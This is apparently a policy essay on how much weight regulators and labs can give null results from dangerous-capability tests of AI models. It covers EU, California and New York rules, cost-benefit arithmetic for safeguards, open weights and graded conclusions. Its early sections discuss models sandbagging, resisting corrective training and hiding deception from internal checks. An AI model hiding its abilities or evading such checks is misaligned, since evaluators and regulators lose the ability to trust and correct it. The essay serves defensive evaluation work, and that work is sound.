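Someone who doubts a null result because the model may be hiding its ability reasons much as the CIA did about Iraq's aluminum tubes. The doubt can be legitimate, since models have underperformed when researchers told or trained them to, just as Iraq had deceived inspectors. But the evidence that leading models hide their abilities unprompted is much thinner than the evidence of Iraqi deception was in 2003, so for now the doubt should usually carry less weight than it did then.

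Suspecting that a model hid its ability can cancel a null result, but it gives almost no reason to think the model more dangerous than before the test. Take the earlier test, with a sensitivity of 95%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a 20% prior probability that the model is dangerous. If a capable model were certain to hide its ability successfully, a null result would raise that probability only to 20.8%. The slight rise occurs because the test sometimes flags harmless models.

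Critics would repeat the mistake from Iraq if they kept doubting a negative finding after every check. Suppose a model fails a set of biology tasks and a critic suspects sandbagging. Testers train the model on correct answers, and its score barely moves. The critic replies that the model resisted the training. The testers search its internals for signs of deception and find none, and the critic replies that a model clever enough to sandbag could hide those too. Researchers have shown that each of these can happen, at least in models built for the purpose. But each reply requires the model to have another ability, so the critic should become less confident each time that the model is sandbagging.

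The earlier guess was a 4% chance that a capable model would hide its ability undetected. The training might reduce this to 1%, and if the search of the model's internals would catch half of the remaining cases, the chance falls to 0.5%. A critic who still says 4% should explain to the testers why their checks don't work, for example by pointing to a deliberately locked copy of the model that passed them all.

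Suspicion of sandbagging is better supported when it rests on something other than the failure itself. For example, a model might fail hacking tasks that are clearly part of a test but solve equally hard ones in a customer's code. If this gap in performance disappeared when testers removed the signs of a test, they would have evidence of sandbagging that an incapable model could not have produced.

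## How should a regulator or lab act on a null result?

A lab that has checked a null result for sandbagging and wishful thinking still has to decide which safeguards to use, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept that choice. The law now covers testing and reporting in some detail but sets no standard for how strong a null result has to be.

### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply, though following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

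The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

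Companies that sign the Code must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and guard against sandbagging. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists fine-tuning, better prompts and extra computing power as examples of elicitation methods. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified testers and found none. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, longer than the 18 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't specify what level of access is appropriate.

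By the time of release, a signatory normally has to give the AI Office an unredacted report. The report contains all relevant results, an account of the elicitation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for safety would fail. It also includes at least five randomly chosen transcripts from each evaluation, but five are too few to catch many faults. If a missing tool spoiled 10% of attempts, they would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time. The office would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

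The EU regulator can ask for more transcripts, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a November letter, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

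Signatories have to update the report if the model gains new tools or a larger computing budget, if a serious incident occurs, or if test methods improve materially. They also have to update it every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged. That exception is risky because a company may only discover that new methods bring out more of an old model's ability by testing it again.

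The Code sets no numerical standard for a null result. Each signatory defines its own measurable levels of risk and, for each of the main dangers, must include at least one level that its model has not reached. It therefore has to make at least one negative claim about each main danger. It must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, but it can choose the size of the margin, the number of trials and the level of confidence.

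The American state laws rely more on public disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks. Under the Act, all frontier developers will have to publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so other testers may not learn that an incident has disproved a null result.

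| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; the Act behind it is enforceable | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Elicitation | Must at least match relevant attackers | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but developers disclose it | Not required |
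| Retesting | After material changes, with six-month updates for some models | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule |
| Standard for a null result | A safety margin of unstated size | None | None |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than to show that it ran 40 independent trials after promising 59.

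Many frontier safety frameworks have been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

### Two proposals for stronger rules

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) makes nine recommendations for filling in the Code's general terms. One is that developers report biological uplift in a standard format, because their baselines and methods currently differ too much for their results to be compared. Another is that developers state in advance how they will respond to each capability threshold. Readers of a null result would then know which safeguards the company had avoided by reporting it.

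GovAI also wants separate evaluations for trusted-access programmes, in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions. A null result that depends on filters doesn't apply to a customer for whom the company has switched them off.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and it would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

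Sixty days is enough for the testing period the Code suggests. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one in 2025 would also fit, but with almost no time left to recruit participants or analyse the results. A compulsory wait would reduce deadline pressure, but it would make null results more reliable only if labs used the time for better tests.

### Weighing the remaining risk against the cost

A lab should adopt a safeguard if the probability that the model has the dangerous ability exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the model has that ability. For example, if a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, the lab should adopt it when the probability is above 5%.

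In the earlier example with a 20% prior, a null result from the test with 60% sensitivity leaves the probability at 9.5%. The safeguard's expected benefit is then $95 million, so the lab should add it. A null result from the test with 95% sensitivity leaves the probability at 1.3% and the expected benefit at $13 million, so the lab can do without the safeguard.

The weaker test is useless for this decision because the lab should add the safeguard whether the result is null or positive, and even if it doesn't run the test. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a null result can change the decision only if the test's sensitivity is above 80%. A lab can calculate this threshold before paying for the test.

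The same arithmetic shows how wrong the estimates behind the decision could be without changing it. After a null result from the 95% test, the lab can leave out the safeguard unless it initially put the probability that the model is capable above 50%. If it started at 20%, it would need the safeguard only if a capable model had at least about a 16% chance of hiding its ability undetected. People who disagree about how likely sandbagging is can therefore still agree to leave out the safeguard, as long as they all put that chance below about 16%.

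A lab usually has several safeguards to choose from. The costs below are invented, and each is expressed as a fraction of the harm the safeguard would prevent.

| Safeguard | Cost | Adopt at 1.3%? | Adopt at 9.5%? | Adopt after a positive result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs for investigators | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering dangerous requests | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limiting access to vetted users | 30% | No | No | Yes |

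Even a strong null result doesn't justify removing every safeguard, because some are cheap enough to keep at a probability of 1%.

A company that counts only its own losses will adopt too few safeguards. If it would bear a tenth of the harm, a safeguard that is worthwhile for society at a 5% chance of harm is worthwhile for the company only at 50%. Regulators should therefore count the harm to everyone. They may also want to give extra weight to the largest disasters. Multiplying probability by deaths makes a 1% chance of a million deaths equal to 10,000 certain deaths, but a disaster that kills a million people could also destroy the institutions needed for recovery.

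### Hosted models and open weights

If a null result about a hosted model turns out to be wrong, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or switch the model off, but these measures won't work once the developer has published the weights.

Suppose the better test has reduced the probability of a dangerous ability to 1.3%. If the model is hosted, the developer can leave out the filter and test again in six months. If the developer publishes the weights, its decision now has to hold for as long as people use the model. If there is a 6% chance that new tools or further training will bring an otherwise safe model over the threshold during that time, the total probability rises to about 7.2%. Keeping the weights private is then worthwhile if the resulting loss is 5% of the harm this would prevent if the model were dangerous, even though the same null result was strong enough to justify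 leaving the filter off the hosted model.

Better tools can have larger effects than this example requires, as they did on GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores. But keeping weights private deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could have studied and adapted, and it prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable model. The Code partly allows for this by exempting a model from its rules against theft if a more capable one is available for download.

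A developer that hosts a model can switch it off but can't recover a virus protocol that the model has already given someone. If a null result on hacking turns out to be wrong, the harm is often easier to contain, because companies can patch the flaws that the model found, although some attackers may get in first. The safest way to publish weights is to host the model first and release the weights only after the null result has held up in at least one round of testing with improved methods.

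### Conclusions in grades

The IAEA had to change its methods and its wording after missing Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. In 1997 it introduced the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. Kelley writes that the agency has to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

The IAEA now matches each conclusion to the access behind it:

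| What the state has accepted | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|
| No safeguards agreement in force | Nothing |
| Safeguards on particular items only | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Safeguards on all its nuclear material | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| The same, with an Additional Protocol and a completed evaluation | All material remained in peaceful use |

The International Atomic Energy Agency can conclude that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if it has found no sign that the state diverted any of it. To reach the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, the agency must also have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It reassesses both conclusions each year, so a state can lose the broader one.

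AI evaluators could offer conclusions of different scope, with broader ones requiring more evidence. A basic conclusion would cover only the model version and the tasks tested. A stronger one would state that attackers with specified resources could not get the dangerous ability out of the model. To support it, testers would need to remove the safeguards and use better elicitation than those attackers could. A broader conclusion would also cover abilities the model might be hiding and other models the developer had not submitted. Evaluators would then need to fine-tune the model, read the training records and check what other models the company was running.

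In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction for large-scale computing. Inspectors would have to check that a country's declared uses of AI chips followed the rules, and separately that it had no undeclared ones. These checks need different methods, such as rerunning a declared computation for the first and looking for hidden data centres for the second. The paper adds that when a model passes a technical test, it may still be unclear whether the test addresses the danger that worried policymakers.

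Grades would give companies a reason to allow more access, because a company that refused could get only the basic conclusion, and nobody would have to accuse it of hiding anything. But customers might treat the basic grade as a certificate of safety, so the sentence that gives the grade should also state what the conclusion doesn't cover. Someone other than the developer should award the grade, just as states don't write their own IAEA conclusions.

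For now, evaluators mostly can't support the broader conclusion. Nobody has an inventory of a model's abilities to check results against, as nuclear inspectors check measured uranium against a state's accounts. Given how badly the blue team did in the auditing game, evaluators couldn't credibly claim to have ruled out hidden abilities in a frontier model. They can sometimes support the conclusion about specified attackers. For the danger of AI acting on its own, they should usually stop at the basic conclusion.

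### What a usable null report contains

A report of a null result should give a sceptical reader enough information to decide whether the result justifies leaving out a safeguard. The example below is for an invented hacking test, where the developer has set its threshold at breaking into 5% of networks typical of small companies.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is below the 5% threshold |
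| Threat model | One person with basic programming skills who spends up to $100 on the model per target. States and AI acting on its own are excluded |
| Model version | Final release version with safeguards removed; digital fingerprint recorded |
| Effort | 150 networks at $200 each, after fine-tuning on 500 expert solutions |
| Sensitivity check | Found the ability in 38 of 40 reference models that had it, half of them trained to hide it, and in 2 of 40 that lacked it |
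| Bound | No successes; at most 2.8% at 95% confidence |
| Access | Two outside teams had 25 working days, could fine-tune the model and saw all logs, but did not see the training data |
| Dissent | One team thinks a real sandbagger would be harder to catch, and puts the sensitivity at 75% |
| Expiry date | Six months after the last test |
| Retest triggers | Further training, new tools, a halving of the price, a serious incident, or a method that greatly improves a similar model's score |

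The bound allows for similarities between the tasks. The testers built the 150 networks from 30 templates, five from each. With a correlation of 0.1 within templates, they count as about 107 independent networks. Treating all 150 as independent would have given a bound of 2.0%.

The sensitivity check, which current reports usually lack, gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With those rates, a null result lowers a reader's probability that the model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 1.3%. But because the check used 40 reference models, the sensitivity could be as low as 85% at 95% confidence, which would leave a probability of 3.8%. Both probabilities are below the 5% at which the filter becomes worthwhile.

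The dissenting team's estimate would leave 6.2%, which is above it. The decision therefore depends on whether the reference models were too easy to catch. The developer could settle much of this question by asking another team to build reference models that are harder to catch, and could keep the filter on until it has the results.

The price of using the model matters because the threat model limits an attacker to $100 per target, while the testers spent $200. If the price halves, the attacker can afford as much computing as the testers used, and the safety margin disappears even though the model hasn't changed.

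Signatories to the EU Code already have to tell the AI Office what elicitation methods they used, what access they gave evaluators and what conditions would undermine their conclusion. The Code doesn't specifically require a measured sensitivity, a numerical bound or an expiry date for each finding, but the office could ask for them in guidance. The public usually gets only a summary. Developers should keep dangerous biological details out of it, but publishing a confidence bound or an expiry date would hardly help an attacker.

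### Objections

Testing on this scale is expensive. Researchers at the European Commission say evaluations that give more insight into risk tend to need more time, data, computing power or sensitive access. In the invented example, computing costs at most $30,000 for the 150 trials on the model itself, but up to $2.4 million for the same procedure on 80 reference models. Staff costs would add to both figures.

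The test can still save money. If the harm avoided is $1 billion and the filter costs $50 million, a lab without a test should always add the filter. With the 95% test, it can leave the filter out in the 77% of cases that end in a null result, which saves an average of $38.5 million. The dangerous models that the test misses add $10 million of expected harm, so the test is worth $28.5 million, more than ten times its computing cost. Developers could reduce that cost by sharing the reference models and reusing the results until the procedure changes. For a minor update or a cheap safeguard, a full test may not be worth it, and the lab can keep the safeguard.

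Delay is harder to avoid when a test involves human participants. But a lab can release a hosted model with full safeguards while a slow trial runs, and relax them if the trial finds nothing, so most users would wait only for the less restricted version. This doesn't help if the danger comes from the lab's own use of the model, which may begin months before release. Amodei's proposed waiting period suits that case better.

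The starting probability, the harm and part of the cost are matters of judgment, so critics may also object that the calculations make guesses look more precise than they are. But a lab that refuses to state these inputs still has to choose its safeguards, and its choice implies a view about how likely the danger is. Stelling and colleagues argue for stating the acceptable probability and severity of harm because outsiders can then notice if a company lowers its standards. The numbers are less misleading if the report gives ranges and identifies which inputs, if changed, would reverse the decision. Where nobody has a defensible estimate of sensitivity, as with AI acting on its own, the report should leave the figure out and explain why.

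These duties could also burden small developers most. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic could afford requirements that might drive out a smaller competitor. California and New York limit the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail and ask the AI Office for help. Its drafters expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold.

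A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, because a small company can build a capable model by adapting someone else's. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models is better targeted. It lets a company skip outside testing if quick benchmarks show that its model is no more capable than one with an accepted safety assessment, provided the company knows enough about both models and has no other reason to expect a greater risk.

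But if the null result for the older model was wrong, the conclusion about the newer one rests on the same error. When a model no longer qualifies as a reference model, the Code gives companies up to six months to find another or complete the full process, which is a long time to leave a dangerous model on the market. Companies that rely on another model's null result should therefore also adopt its expiry date and retest triggers.
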